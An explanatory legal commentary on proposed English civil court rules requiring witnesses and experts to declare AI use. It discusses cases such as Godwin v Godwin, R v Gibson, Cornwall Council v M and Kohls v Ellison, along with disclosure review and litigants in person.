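The result is clearer with a grammar tool. The witness writes "I think it was red", and the tool, set to make prose more confident, suggests "it was red". The witness accepts the suggestion along with thirty others. This would have been confusing in February, because the group treated grammar correction as an administrative use but also listed "strengthening" the evidence as something AI must not do. The October test does not depend on the category. The tool has influenced the substantive content because the witness was unsure about the colour and the statement now presents it as certain. Changing "I think it were red" to "I think it was red" would not have influenced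 the substantive content.

The High Court dealt with a dispute of this kind in *Godwin v Godwin* in April 2026. Doughty Street Chambers' *The dangers of using AI to assist with witness statements* describes the case, in which Judge Klein, sitting in the Business and Property Courts in Leeds, had to decide a family's dispute over the disposition of a body after death. Jason Godwin and his former wife had both submitted statements drafted with "limited assistance" from a "digital assistant", which turned out to be ChatGPT. They told the court that they had written the first drafts themselves and used ChatGPT only for grammar, spelling and presentation. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Godwin v Godwin*, they maintained that it had not added, removed or rearranged any words, which is hard to reconcile with using it for grammar.

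The judge could not compare the statements with the first drafts, which were not before the court. He also thought that people don't ordinarily call an AI tool "a digital assistant", and that these technically sophisticated witnesses had no compelling reason to choose ChatGPT over a standard spell-checker. As Reed Smith reported, the judge could not be sure that the statements were in the witnesses' own words, so he approached the evidence with caution. He did not find that ChatGPT had changed anything important, but the witnesses were at a disadvantage because they could not show that it hadn't. This suggests that anyone who uses such a tool should at least keep the original draft.

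In the fourth example, a witness to a road accident two years ago tries to refresh their memory by describing what they recall to a chatbot and answering its questions, one of which is whether the van might have been speeding. A week later the witness tells a solicitor that the van was going too fast, and the solicitor writes this down by hand. Whether the declaration covers this depends on small differences in wording. Legal Futures describes a statement "prepared through the use of" an AI tool, which seems not to fit a conversation that took place before anyone began drafting. If the test is whether AI influenced the content, the chatbot may well have done so. The witness may be the person least able to tell, because people do not reliably notice when a suggestion has become a memory.

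In the last example, a solicitor has AI summarise 4,000 emails and shows the witness two pages of the result. The summary leaves out an email in which the witness approved a delay. With the summary in front of them, the witness states that they objected to the delay from the start. Lawyers routinely show witnesses documents and chronologies, and this sort of preparation worried the lawyers who spoke to Law360. The witness may not know that AI wrote the summary. They could declare in good faith that AI had not influenced the statement, while the solicitor knew that it might have.

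The transcript and the email summary both show a weakness in asking only the witness. PD 57AC avoids this weakness by having the witness and the lawyer each sign for their part of the process. The proposed practice direction could do the same, with little extra work, by having the lawyer certify how the firm prepared the statement.

The rule committee could also narrow "influenced". A declaration that no AI tool had supplied or changed a fact in the statement, or changed how sure the witness was of it, would cover the faulty transcript and the missing "I think". Witnesses could understand it. It would leave the chatbot conversation to the existing rules on coaching, and the email summary to the rules about which documents a witness has seen. The working group wanted the practice direction to include guidance on preparing witness statements, so the committee can put examples like these there.

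### Two criminal cases

Two appeals in 2026 show how AI can affect a witness's evidence. Both were criminal, so neither the CPR nor the proposed practice direction would have applied to them.

In *R v Gibson*, decided in September, a police officer used Microsoft Copilot to write a victim personal statement, in which a victim describes the effect of a crime before the judge passes sentence. The officer uploaded the transcript of the victim's interview and asked for "the most impactful victim personal statement possible". The officer also quoted the sentencing guideline, asked for a statement that would meet its higher category of harm, and said the goal was to achieve the highest sentence and make a judge weep.

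The Court of Appeal called this "deplorable" and said that no officer should prepare a witness statement in this way. But it held that the statement had not increased the 44-month sentence, so the appeal failed on this point. According to Dolan and Hill, the sentencing judge had recognised the statement as rhetoric and relied on only a few facts that the victim had actually described in interview, including that the offender wore a balaclava and that she feared he meant to kill her. The officer has since left frontline duties and is under investigation.

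Copilot worked from a genuine interview, and the material facts were true. The harm came from the statement's emphasis and tone, which a check for invented facts would have missed. A declaration that AI had not "generated or influenced" the statement would have been false on any reading, but the victim would have had to sign it even though the officer wrote the prompt. A solicitor could put a civil witness in the same position, which is perhaps the best reason to have the lawyer sign something too.

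The other case began as a rape trial at Lewes Crown Court. The complainant, the only prosecution witness, went home during cross-examination and found screenshots to show where they had been on the night in question. At the defence's request, the judge ordered a full download of the complainant's phone. The download contained two documents with a summary of the complainant's account and 24 likely questions from a defence lawyer, each with a suggested answer. The introduction included a promise to show the complainant "how strong and consistent your account actually is". When asked who had written this, the complainant said they had "put stuff into AI" to prepare for court. The trial judge decided that this was coaching, that a fair trial had become impossible and that the case must stop.

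In June, the Court of Appeal reversed that decision and ordered a retrial (*R v FGD*, 2026). The judges agreed that nobody may coach a witness "by any means", and said witnesses should be firmly discouraged from using AI to prepare their evidence. But stopping a trial is a last resort, and they thought a jury could deal with this problem if it saw the documents and heard a strong warning from the judge. They gave two main reasons. The complainant had apparently given their main account in a recorded police interview years before using AI, so only the answers in cross-examination were in doubt. There was also a complete record of the AI's coaching, whereas human coaching usually happens in private.

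The law firm Dechert notes that the ban on coaching applies equally in civil cases, although lawyers may familiarise witnesses with court procedure. Peters & Peters' *Don't prompt the witness* (2026) advises solicitors to tell witnesses not to use AI to "rehearse, refine or test" their evidence, and to keep a record of this advice.

The reassuring part of the judgment applies less well to civil cases. A civil witness rarely has a recorded interview from before the dispute. Their written statement is often their first full account, and at trial it normally replaces the evidence they would otherwise give in answer to their own barrister's questions. If AI has affected the statement, there may be no unaffected account to compare it with. Emails and other documents from the time can help, but they seldom cover everything a witness says. The case for some protection at the drafting stage is therefore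 stronger in the civil courts than in the criminal courts.

### What a false declaration could cost

The most serious consequence of falsely signing a statement of truth is contempt of court, under rule 32.14 of the CPR, with a maximum sentence of two years in prison. If the rule committee puts the AI declaration in the body of the witness statement, the statement of truth would presumably cover it too. If the declaration becomes a separate form, the committee would have to specify the consequences of signing it falsely.

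Few witnesses would be at real risk of being found in contempt, because it must be proved to the criminal standard and bringing a case needs the court's permission. A witness who honestly but wrongly thought that a grammar tool had changed nothing important would not be in contempt. A dishonest witness could claim to have thought the same, and that claim would be easier to believe if the word "influenced" were left vague.

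Judges are much more likely to give the evidence less weight, as happened in *Godwin*. They need no new power or proof of dishonesty to do this. For a party whose case rests on one witness, reduced weight can be as bad as losing the evidence. If the witness is an employee or a neighbour with nothing at stake, the party who called them bears the loss.

A judge can also exclude evidence. The judges in *FGD* thought a criminal court might have to consider this in an extreme case of AI preparation, and rule 32.1 gives civil judges a broad power to control evidence. More often, judges hear the witness and then reject the evidence. The High Court did so in *UAB Business Enterprise v Oneta* in early 2026, after finding that a claimant, Mr Jakstys, had been coached during cross-examination through smart glasses connected to his phone. According to Bristows' *Witness Coaching 2.0* (2026), the judge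 rejected his evidence entirely, including his written statement.

The declaration could also penalise honest witnesses. According to press accounts, it can only state that AI did not generate or influence the content, so a witness who let a chatbot rewrite two paragraphs cannot truthfully sign it. The court may refuse to admit a statement that does not comply with PD 32, and a new practice direction might well carry a similar sanction. A witness who admitted using AI could then have their evidence excluded, while one who concealed it could have theirs admitted. Redrafting the statement from the interview notes would help in some cases, but not if the witness's memory has already changed.

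An alternative would let the witness explain what AI did and leave the judge to decide how much it matters. Dolan and Hill suggest either a statement of truth confirming that AI did not produce the witness statement, or a statement that the witness used AI to assist. They note that House of Lords committees recently adopted the second approach for written evidence. The Civil Justice Council chose something closer to that approach for experts. For witnesses of fact, a default negative declaration with room for an explained exception would probably encourage more candour than a simple ban.

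### How anyone would detect one

In the reported cases, AI use came to light through questions, odd wording and luck. The law firm Ashurst recommends that if a statement does not sound like the witness, the witness should be asked in cross-examination whether they used AI and how. A declaration would help by giving the barrister a specific assertion to test. A witness who had to admit that it was untrue would lose credibility on the rest of their evidence.

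Differences between the written and spoken evidence are another sign. In *Oneta*, the judge found that Mr Jakstys's witness statements were "full of arguments, opinions and submissions" that were not his own. He hesitated in the witness box, tried to "stick to a script" and gave answers that did not match his statements. Lewis Silkin's *Not so smart glasses* (2026) also records that those statements purported to comply with PD 57AC. PD 57AC is the strictest regime available for witness statements, yet it had not kept another person's arguments out of them. The judge learned from cross-examination how little of the evidence was the witness's own.

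Electronic records can be much more revealing than a witness's manner, but opponents seldom see them. The documents in *FGD* were found only because the complainant had produced late screenshots about something else, which led to the search of the phone. In a civil case, legal professional privilege usually protects a solicitor's interview notes and earlier drafts from the other side, even though these would show whether "I think" had been cut from "I think it was red".

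The working group recognised part of this problem in February, when it warned that AI-assisted statements could mislead unless somebody had to keep the notes or recording of the witness's interview. None of the press accounts of the final report mentions such a duty. It would be useful even if the material stayed privileged, because a solicitor who had to keep the recording could check the statement against it and would find it harder to sign off a draft that departed from it. Without this duty or something similar, many false declarations will go unnoticed, particularly in cases that settle. The declaration would then have its main effect earlier, when a solicitor has to explain it to the witness and ask what AI tools they have been using.

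### Translated statements

Witnesses who do not speak English pose a separate problem, because someone else has to supply every word the judge reads. PD 32 requires a witness statement to be in the witness's own language. If that is not English, the party relying on it must file the original with a translation, and the translator must certify that the translation is accurate. (The interim report attributes this rule to PD 23, apparently by mistake.)

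The working group consulted on three ways of allowing for AI:

- Human translators could use AI, provided they still signed the certificate. The group asked whether, in that case, anyone needed to enquire further.
- Parties could rely on publicly available machine translation if they named the tool, and the other side could check the result by using it themselves.
- Only lawyers could use machine translation, and they would have to name the tool. The group itself thought this "unduly restrictive".

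Leaving the human translator responsible fits the group's approach to lawyers' own documents. It has the same weakness, because a busy translator can certify a machine translation after a quick look.

Public machine translation would save money, and the group did not want to discourage it among people who cannot pay a translator. However, the proposed check is poor, because running the same text through the same tool will often reproduce the same mistake. The other side would learn more from a different tool, and most from someone who speaks the language. Keeping the original matters because it lets the other side recheck any sentence that becomes important.

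Translation is also a difficult case for the new declaration. A machine that translates a Polish statement generates all of the English text, but an accurate translation does not alter the substance of what the witness said. The witness could then truthfully make the declaration about the Polish original, provided that AI had not influenced it. An inaccurate translation might turn a guess into a certainty, as the grammar tool did, and a witness who speaks no English could not be expected to notice. It would be fairer to make the witness responsible for the original and the translator responsible for the English.

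Legal Futures, Carolino and Local Government Lawyer mention no recommendation on translation in their accounts of the final report. For now, translators must still provide a certificate, whether or not they used AI.

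## The declaration for expert witnesses

The Civil Justice Council would let experts use AI in ways that it would rule out for witnesses of fact. An engineer could have AI analyse photographs of a cracked wall, or a doctor could have it summarise a patient's records, and the court could still accept the resulting report. The expert would have to declare what AI had done, in addition to the several formal statements that experts already make in their reports.

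### What experts must already tell the court

Part 35 of the Civil Procedure Rules governs expert evidence. A party needs the court's permission to rely on an expert, whom it normally chooses and pays. Rule 35.3 nevertheless gives experts a duty to help the court on matters within their expertise, and this duty overrides any obligation to the people who instruct or pay them. A surgeon hired by an injured claimant must therefore tell the court if the injury seems older than the accident.

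PD 35 requires experts to give details in their reports of the literature and other material they relied on, make clear which facts they know personally, and summarise the range of opinion where their profession is divided. If somebody else carried out a test or measurement, the expert must identify that person, give their qualifications and state whether the expert supervised the work.

Paragraph 3.3 of PD 35 prescribes the expert's statement of truth. Ordinary witnesses vouch for facts, but experts also vouch for their opinions. They confirm that they have distinguished the facts within their own knowledge from those that are not, that the former are true, and that the opinions are their "true and complete professional opinions". An expert who consults a chatbot can honestly sign this if they then work through the problem independently, but not if they copy its conclusion without forming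 a view of their own.

The CJC's *Guidance for the Instruction of Experts in Civil Claims* (2014) advises experts and the solicitors who instruct them, and experts must state in their reports that they are aware of it. It suggests testing an expert's independence by asking whether they would give the same opinion if another party had given them the same instructions. Under the guidance, experts should also explain the methods used in any scientific or technical tests. The CJC wrote this guidance eight years before ChatGPT appeared, and the working group now wants to revise it to deal with AI.

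These rules arguably cover some uses of AI already. A radiologist who uses software to measure a tumour on a scan is relying on a measurement and ought to explain where it came from. But PD 35 does not clearly require the radiologist to mention that a chatbot drafted the discussion of the results.

### Why the rule differs from the one for witnesses

A witness's memory cannot be replaced, so if AI changes the account, the original may be lost. The working group's declaration for witnesses is therefore a promise that AI has not changed the account. An expert's opinion, by contrast, rests on data and reasoning that another expert can examine and often repeat.

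Suppose a forensic accountant has to sort 60,000 payments from a company's bank account into business and personal spending. AI sorts them in an hour. The accountant checks a random sample of 500 payments by hand and finds 12 misclassified, an error rate of 2.4%. A court would lose useful evidence if it refused to consider this analysis, and sorting the payments by hand might produce just as many mistakes. However, if the accountant does not mention the software, the other side's expert will not know to ask about its errors, including whether they favour the party paying the accountant.

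Carolino reported that the working group based its recommendation on transparency and a level playing field between the parties. The expert's declaration would have to be detailed enough for the evidence to be "scrutinised and tested effectively by opposing parties and the court", as quoted by Legal Futures. Stating only that the accountant "used AI tools" would not meet this standard, because it would not give the other side enough information to test the evidence.

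Press accounts leave it unclear whether an expert who has not used AI would have to say so. Legal Futures describes the expert's declaration as similar to the witness's, which states that AI did not shape the content. Carolino refers only to a declaration about AI use. If only experts who had used AI had to make a declaration, a report without one could mean that the expert had not used AI or had forgotten to mention it. Asking every expert to state what AI they used, even if the answer is "none", would take a few seconds and remove the ambiguity.

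### From every use to influential use

In February the working group proposed that experts explain every non-administrative use of AI and name the tool. The Law Gazette's summary of the interim proposals, that witness statements and expert reports might need a declaration that AI had not helped to generate them, fits the rule for witnesses better than the one for experts. By October the group had narrowed the experts' duty to AI that "generated or influenced" the substantive content, the same test as for witnesses. Experts would name the tool only in exceptional cases.

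The narrower duty spares experts from listing uses that made no difference. The Academy of Experts, a professional body for expert witnesses, published guidance on AI in January 2026. According to The Transparency Project's *How far can CoPilot be used in writing social work assessments* (2026), the guidance's list of possible uses begins with self-education, such as asking AI to explain a complex technical concept. If an engineer asked a chatbot to explain an unfamiliar welding technique and a textbook later made the conversation irrelevant, the engineer would have had to report it under the February proposal but could leave it out under the October version.

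The disadvantage is that experts now decide for themselves what influenced them. An AI literature search may find nine studies that support an opinion and miss two that contradict it. An expert who reads the nine, forms an honest view and writes every word of the report may not think that AI influenced it. PD 35 already requires the expert to summarise the range of opinion, but an expert who has not seen the other two studies cannot do that properly. Under the February version, the other side would have learned that AI had done the search, and so where to look for a gap.

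Discarded results could also go undisclosed. A property valuer might ask three AI models for a figure, get three different answers and use only the one that suits the client. The valuer could argue that the other two had no influence on the report. A duty to explain every use of AI would have required the valuer to disclose all three.

Experts will seldom have to name the tool, but this matters less. The Bar Council's case for naming the product is stronger for experts than for lawyers, because an expert's results may depend on it. But a name alone shows very little, because products change every few months under the same name, and the same product can do excellent or useless work depending on what the expert gives it. The other side can also ask about the tool, since Part 35 lets a party put written questions to the other side's expert once, within 28 days of receiving the report, to clarify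 what it means.

### Joanna Smith's advice to start now

Mrs Justice Joanna Smith, the working group's deputy chair, explained the recommendation to experts eight days after the final report came out. She was the keynote speaker at the Expert Witness Conference in London on 6 November, held by Bond Solon, which trains expert witnesses. Solicitors Journal's *High Court judge to speak on AI* (2026) gave the date in advance.

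Smith said the group envisaged a declaration that might cover the methodology and, "exceptionally although not always", the tool, and confirm that AI was appropriate for the purpose (So, 2026, *UK judge instructs expert witnesses to be transparent about AI use*).

The forensic accountant's methodology would include what data the software received, what the accountant asked it to do with them, and how the accountant checked the results. It should include the sample of 500 payments, because the error rate is probably the most useful fact in the declaration.

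Confirming that AI was appropriate is harder. The accountant is an expert in accounts and may know little about why the software confuses a director's holiday with a business trip. They could still say that the software was a sensible choice for sorting payments, that they had tested it on this company's records and that the errors were too few to affect the conclusion. An expert who can't say anything like this should probably not have used the tool. This part of the declaration is an opinion, so the other side can challenge it like any other in the report.

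The tool's name would matter where the result depends on the tool. If the accountant used specialist fraud-detection software with published error rates, the other side would need the name to look them up. They would learn nothing useful from the name of a common chatbot that corrected the accountant's prose.

Smith encouraged experts not to wait for the rule but to start telling the court and their solicitors immediately about AI that might "directly or even indirectly generate or influence" their evidence. She warned that those who did not could face searching questions in cross-examination. The word "indirectly" goes further than the wording the press quoted from the final report, and would probably cover the literature search. So's summary of the recommendation is narrower, referring to AI that produced or informed a significant part of a report. The rule committee will have to choose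 between them, and until it does, a cautious expert would be sensible to follow the judge's advice.

Her main reason was that experts still owe the court independence, objectivity, transparency and professional competence, whatever software they use. She thought the greatest danger was the gradual loss of independent judgement, or "the outsourcing of your opinions to an AI agent". She also mentioned poor oversight, inadequate training and experts who do not understand what their tools can do.

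Smith advised experts to check, when first instructed, whether they are free to use AI at all, since intellectual property, data protection or their regulator's rules might prevent it. They should then tell their solicitor what they intend to do, even if the instructions do not mention AI. This is good advice, because a solicitor who learns about the AI after the expert has finished can do little except commission another report, which may again need the court's permission.

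A conference speech has no legal force, so an expert who ignores it breaks no new rule. But the speaker is a senior High Court judge who helped to design the proposed rule, and barristers can now ask experts in the witness box why they ignored her.

### How many experts use AI

Bond Solon surveyed 525 experts in 2025 and found that 20% had used AI in their work as expert witnesses. Most of these used it to help with research. Others used it to rephrase text, check grammar and spelling, or calculate results from data, according to *AI*, a note by the law firm Kennedys on what courts expect of experts. Rephrasing and calculation can both change a report's content, so several of these uses might need a declaration.

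The survey also found that 89% of respondents wanted specific guidance, and it attributed the fairly low use of AI to fear of "inviting unintended criticism". That fear could have made some experts reluctant to admit using AI, which would make 20% an underestimate. The figure is also more than a year old, and use has probably risen since.

More worryingly, 14% of the experts Bond Solon surveyed said they would accept instructions from a solicitor who insisted on supplying a draft report written by AI. If the sample was 525, that is about 70 people. The Law Gazette reported that at least one respondent had received such a request. Mr Justice Waksman, who was then in charge of the Technology and Construction Court, told the 2025 conference that a solicitor who did this committed "a gross breach of duty".

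The expert in that situation would not have used AI personally, so they could truthfully sign a declaration that covered only their own use, even after adopting a draft that the solicitor had generated with AI. The wording should therefore cover AI used by anyone who contributed to the report. The existing statement of truth would already make most experts hesitate, because they would find it difficult to describe somebody else's draft as their own complete professional opinion.

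### Three experts who got into trouble

*Cornwall Council v M and others* [2026] EWFC 306 is the closest English example, although it comes from the family courts, where Part 35 does not apply. Judge Flexman heard the case in Truro in September 2026. The local authority had applied for care orders for three children after extensive physical abuse in the family, and their father wanted relatives abroad to look after them. An independent social worker, instructed as an expert, wrote five assessments, some of them addendum reports, of the parents and of relatives who might care for the children. The Transparency Project explains that courts usually give such an expert's conclusions considerable weight compared with those of the local authority's own social workers, and that the reports take time and money to obtain.

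The social worker did not mention AI in her first assessment. In the second, after being questioned, she said that she had made limited use of Microsoft Copilot and had not used it for her professional analysis. She also said that she had checked the reports and was fully responsible for their contents. But later reports contained comments that Copilot had apparently made about its own drafting. One described the new version as "about half the length" and "more likely to withstand cross-examination". Another praised the wording for keeping the tone "balanced and analytical". Anyone who had read the reports carefully before submitting them would have deleted these comments.

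The judge had no significant objection to Copilot transcribing conversations or correcting grammar and spelling. He considered it a closed and secure tool, and thought such edits to language and presentation were low-risk. But according to So, he found that AI had influenced a significant part of the expert's report, and he could not give the evidence considerable weight. The social worker's assurance in the second assessment did not help her much once the later reports contradicted it.

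The practice direction for experts in family cases already requires them to account for other people's involvement in a report, and the judge also thought that this could extend to software, including AI. A civil judge could try the same approach with PD 35, which has a similar requirement for tests and measurements. The fit is slightly awkward, since PD 35 also requires the expert to state the qualifications of whoever did the work.

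His view of transcription may be too relaxed. The Transparency Project also describes research by the legal charity JUSTICE into local authority social workers who use AI to record and write up their meetings. The recordings are not kept, and the software tends to fill in gaps. A social worker who gives evidence months later may be unable to tell whether the written version is right. An expert who relies on such a transcript has used AI for an administrative purpose, yet any mistake in the transcript becomes part of the factual basis of the expert's opinion.

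The expert in *Kohls v Ellison*, decided by a federal court in Minnesota in January 2025, made the simpler mistake of citing two academic articles that did not exist, as Mosby recounts in *Why you must verify AI-generated content in your expert report*. He was a Stanford professor who studies deception and technology, and the state relied on his written declaration to defend a law against deepfakes in election campaigns. He had used GPT-4o while drafting the declaration. He stood by his opinions, and explained that he had left placeholders for citations in his draft, which the model had apparently filled in.

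Judge Laura Provinzino accepted that he was a genuine expert, but excluded his evidence and refused to let the state submit a corrected version. Bond Solon's *Experts would be wise to heed a recent warning to lawyers* (2025) quotes her remark that an expert on AI and misinformation had "fallen victim to the siren call of relying too heavily on AI". She also suggested that lawyers may now need to ask their witnesses whether they have used AI and how they verified the results. Smith's advice that experts should tell their solicitors first would have much the same effect.

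The professor could have accurately described his use of GPT-4o in a declaration and still missed the false citations. To catch them, he needed to look up every article. A declaration might have prompted him to do so if it had required him to confirm that he had.

In *Matter of Weber* (2024), a New York dispute over a trust, an expert had used Copilot to check his calculation of the damages. According to the Expert Witness Institute's *How not to use AI in expert evidence*, he could not recall what he had asked it, identify its sources or explain how it had reached its results. The judge typed a similar question into Copilot on three of the court's computers and got three slightly different answers, between about $948,000 and $951,000. This showed that knowing which tool the expert had used was not enough to reproduce his check. The court also needed his exact instructions and Copilot's reply,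 which he had not kept.

### A specimen declaration

Nobody has published official wording for the expert's declaration. In the example below, a fictional social worker has assessed an injured claimant's care needs for a civil claim and used AI in roughly the way the Cornwall expert described.

> **This is an illustration only.** I used Microsoft Copilot to transcribe my interviews and to shorten sections 4 to 6 of my draft. I did not ask it for facts, opinions or recommendations. I checked the transcripts against the recordings and the shortened sections against my draft, and corrected two passages where the meaning had changed. I consider this use appropriate because I had already reached my conclusions and could check every change. I have read every source I cite. I have kept my draft, my instructions to Copilot and its replies.

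This is fewer than 100 words. Under the October proposal, the social worker could probably leave out the tool's name, and might not need to mention the transcription if it was accurate. The sentence about sources goes beyond what Smith described, but *Kohls* is a good reason to include it.

The Cornwall expert would have had trouble signing the specimen declaration. Copilot's stray comments were still in the text, which is hard to reconcile with her having checked the shortened sections against a draft. According to one comment, the new version clearly separated facts, analysis and recommendation. This suggests that Copilot had reworked the analysis, or at least had been given it, although she had told the court that AI played no part in her professional analysis. Her assurance was too general to test, whereas with the specimen a barrister could have asked to see the earlier draft and the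 two corrected passages.

The timing of her declaration would also have mattered, because she gave her explanation in the second of five assessments and the problems appeared afterwards. Experts should make a new declaration with each report, including addendum reports, since they may well use AI differently each time.

The specimen would not have prevented everything, because an expert in a hurry could paste it into all five reports without doing any of the checks. If the Cornwall expert had deleted Copilot's comments, the judge might never have learned how much Copilot had contributed, and a false declaration might have made him trust the reports more. A declaration is most useful against experts who are careless but honest, because they might notice while filling it in that they have not done what it describes.

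### Burden, privilege and unequal treatment

Experts might reasonably complain about the extra work. AI is now part of word processors, search engines and medical record systems, and a doctor who writes hundreds of short injury reports a year for modest fees cannot record every suggestion the software makes. Law360 reported lawyers' concern that routine research might count as "influencing" a witness's evidence. That could be a bigger problem for experts, because research is a large part of their work.

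An expert in doubt about the declaration can add a sentence explaining what happened, whereas a witness who is unsure whether AI influenced their statement may be unable to sign theirs. For most reports the declaration would be short, and an expert who has saved several hours by using AI can spare ten minutes to describe how they used it. A doctor who writes hundreds of reports could use standard wording for a standard process, provided it was true each time.

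Disputes over the declaration could cost more. A party with a weak case might respond to a declaration with pages of questions about prompts and software versions, hoping to discredit the expert or run up costs. Part 35 gives judges a way to stop this, because it limits written questions to clarification and requires them to be proportionate. Some experts may prefer to avoid AI altogether, and the survey suggests that fear of criticism was already putting them off in 2025. But a clear rule could equally reassure them, since it would confirm that using AI is allowed.

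Privilege is a more difficult objection. An expert's earlier drafts are normally privileged, so the other side cannot see them. An expert's conversation with a chatbot may be a kind of draft, and may also contain confidential material from the solicitor. Suppose an engineer asks AI to find the weakest points in their opinion, then fixes them. This precaution is sensible and probably improves the report, but AI has clearly influenced the content. If the engineer had to hand over the conversation, the other side would receive a ready-made list of questions for cross-examination, and few experts would run that check again.

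The rule committee could borrow the compromise that Part 35 already uses for instructions. The expert must state the substance of all material instructions, and those instructions are not privileged. But the court will not order disclosure of a specific document containing them, or let the other side question the expert about them, unless there are reasonable grounds to think the expert's account is inaccurate or incomplete. If the same rule applied to AI, the engineer would have to describe the check but could keep the conversation private. In a case like Cornwall, the stray comments would give the court good reason to look further. The compromise only works if experts keep their records, so the revised guidance should tell them to.

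The scheme also treats experts less favourably than lawyers, since a barrister can use AI without mentioning it. The Association of Personal Injury Lawyers, in its April 2026 response to the Civil Justice Council, argued that a document should need no declaration if it clearly identifies the lawyer who takes professional responsibility for it. An expert's report also identifies a responsible professional, and the expert signs a statement of truth, which the author of a skeleton argument does not do.

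The best argument for treating experts differently from lawyers is that judges can check a lawyer's work, because they know the law and can look up a case. They hear from a metallurgist because they know little about metal, so they have to rely much more on understanding how the metallurgist reached the opinion. Some experts also belong to no regulated profession, although others, such as surgeons, could lose their licence for misleading a court.

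Treating AI and human help differently is harder to defend. A professor may have a junior colleague draft half of a report, then revise and sign it. PD 35 requires the professor to identify a colleague who carried out a test, but does not expressly require the same for one who only drafted text. If AI had drafted the same pages, the professor would need to make a declaration. AI does make some mistakes that a junior colleague is unlikely to make, such as inventing an article, and it cannot reliably explain its reasoning afterwards. But Smith's greatest worry, that experts will sign opinions they did not form, applies equally to both. The rule committee could address both by asking experts to identify any person or tool that drafted a substantial part of the report.

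## Disclosure and people without lawyers

The Civil Justice Council's final report left two subjects for later: AI in disclosure, and the use of AI by litigants in person.

### How software came to search documents

At the disclosure stage, each party shows the other the relevant documents it holds, including those that damage its own case. Part 31 of the Civil Procedure Rules contains the general rules, and PD 57AD has applied in the Business and Property Courts since October 2022. A commercial dispute can involve millions of emails. Lawyers used to search them by keyword and read the results, but keyword searches miss emails that use different words, such as "the usual arrangement" for a bribe.

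In predictive coding, the original form of technology-assisted review, a lawyer reads a sample of the documents and marks each as relevant or not. As Chowdhry (2016) explained in *Predictive coding comes of age*, the software learns from those decisions and applies them to documents that nobody has read. It scores each one for relevance, so the lawyers can concentrate on those with the highest scores.

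Master Matthews was the first English judge to approve predictive coding, in *Pyrrho Investments Ltd v MWB Property Ltd* (2016). Companies were suing directors over payments allegedly resulting from breaches of duty. According to Norton Rose Fulbright's *Predictive coding in the disclosure process*, there were more than 17.6 million documents, and removing duplicates still left 3.1 million. A lawyer reading one a minute would have needed over 50,000 hours. The parties had already agreed to use predictive coding and only wanted the court's approval. An Irish court had imposed it a year earlier, over the defendants' objections.

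Lawyers can now also describe in a prompt what they are looking for and have an AI system assess each document against the description. The Civil Justice Council's interim report noted that this involves far less human oversight. People still have to test the prompt and validate the results, but they need not look at the documents in the final exercise. The working group thought the main issues were still the scope and quality of the search, as in *Pyrrho*. It added the new question of how much a party must reveal about its prompts, how it tested and refined them, and the sample documents it used.

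Suppose a construction company runs a prompt over two million documents, and the AI marks 100,000 as relevant. The company's lawyers take a random sample of 1,500 from the 1.9 million rejected documents and find six that the AI should have kept. That is 0.4%, which suggests that the AI missed about 7,600 relevant documents. Lawyers call this check elusion testing. The result might be acceptable if the missing documents are routine site reports, but not if they include the directors' emails about a cracked beam. The other side would learn much more from the prompt and the test result than from a bare statement that the company had used AI.

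In February the working group saw no "pressing case" for requiring parties to state in their disclosure lists how far they had used AI. It had heard that parties were cooperating, and knew of no dispute in which a court had to intervene. The group acknowledged that this evidence was anecdotal. The absence of disputes is only mildly reassuring, because a party that never receives a document may not know there is anything to dispute. The final report kept this position. Carolino reported that it opposed any declarations about AI beyond those for witnesses of fact and experts.

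### Why guidance has to wait for the PD 57AD review

The final report recommended that the new practice direction include guidance on using AI in disclosure, but "subject to the outcome of the deliberations" of the group reviewing PD 57AD, as Legal Futures quoted it. The President of the King's Bench Division convened this group, the Disclosure Review Working Group, in summer 2024, several months before the CJC decided to look at AI. The group's remit already included technology-assisted review and AI, according to the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Disclosure Review Working Group considering simplification of Practice Direction 57AD*. CJC guidance could therefore have become out of date, or contradicted the revised PD 57AD, within months.

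AI is a fairly small part of the problem facing the Disclosure Review Working Group. Its *Review of Disclosure in the Business and Property Courts* (2026) reports a survey of lawyers, judges and suppliers of disclosure software, conducted between November 2025 and February 2026, which received 215 responses. Only 19% thought the present regime was a success, and 64% disagreed. Two thirds said disclosure now took up a larger share of the cost of a case. In 20 examples respondents supplied, each disclosed document had cost between £4 and £333.

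On AI, some respondents thought that large teams of human reviewers might be less accurate than software, or more expensive. Even so, 67% opposed making technology-assisted review or AI compulsory above a certain volume of documents. Respondents were less sure what the courts would accept. Some wanted guidance on which uses of AI are allowed, what validation a party must do and how it should explain its approach. Others raised a more basic question, whether "technology-assisted review" in the existing rules includes newer AI. One suggestion was a best practice guide that could become part of PD 57AD. (Mr Justice Henshaw gave an early summary of the survey in his *Talk to Leeds Business & Property Courts Forum* (2026), and told his audience that he had condensed the data with the assistance of AI.)

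The review group, chaired by Lord Justice Butcher (Gatehouse Chambers, *Disclosure Review Working Group Publishes Interim Update*, 2026), plans to simplify PD 57AD rather than return to Part 31. In July 2026 it hoped to consult on its recommendations late in the year or early in 2027 (Courts and Tribunals Judiciary, *Disclosure Review Working Group survey of legal sector stakeholders*, 2026). It would then finalise them and put them to the rule committee. If the practice direction on AI is delayed until then, guidance on disclosure is unlikely before the middle of 2027. The committee could avoid delaying the rest of the practice direction by leaving out the disclosure guidance and adding it later.

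The wait makes less sense for other courts. PD 57AD does not apply to an ordinary County Court claim, where a party might also use AI to search a few thousand emails. The principles of testing a search are the same in every court, however, so the committee could adapt whatever the review group produces. It would also need to write the guidance for readers without lawyers. Some survey respondents thought PD 57AD poorly suited to cases involving litigants in person, who would find it very hard to judge whether the other side's AI had searched properly.

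### Why litigants in person were left out, and the dilemma they pose

The working group's remit covered only lawyers and experts, even after it was extended, but respondents to the consultation also asked for guidance on litigants in person. They had good reason to, because a lawyer facing a litigant in person must still read and answer whatever that person's chatbot produces, and the lawyer's client pays for the time.

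The final report recommended that the CJC, working with the rule committee, consider the subject "as a matter of urgency". According to Carolino, the rule committee would then revise the practice direction if the CJC's recommendations required it. This sequence suggests that the practice direction could come into force before anyone has decided how it should treat people without lawyers.

A tenant whose landlord has ignored damp in her flat for a year may be unable to afford a solicitor. If she tells a chatbot what happened, it can draft a claim for her. Sir Geoffrey Vos, then Master of the Rolls, said AI could turn a tenant's "lengthy ramblings" into "a well-ordered intelligible legal claim" in a few minutes, according to Legal Futures' *Vos eyes machine-made decisions for property disputes*. Without the chatbot, she might send the court 20 confused pages or give up. A rule that discouraged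 her from using it could lead her to lose a good claim.

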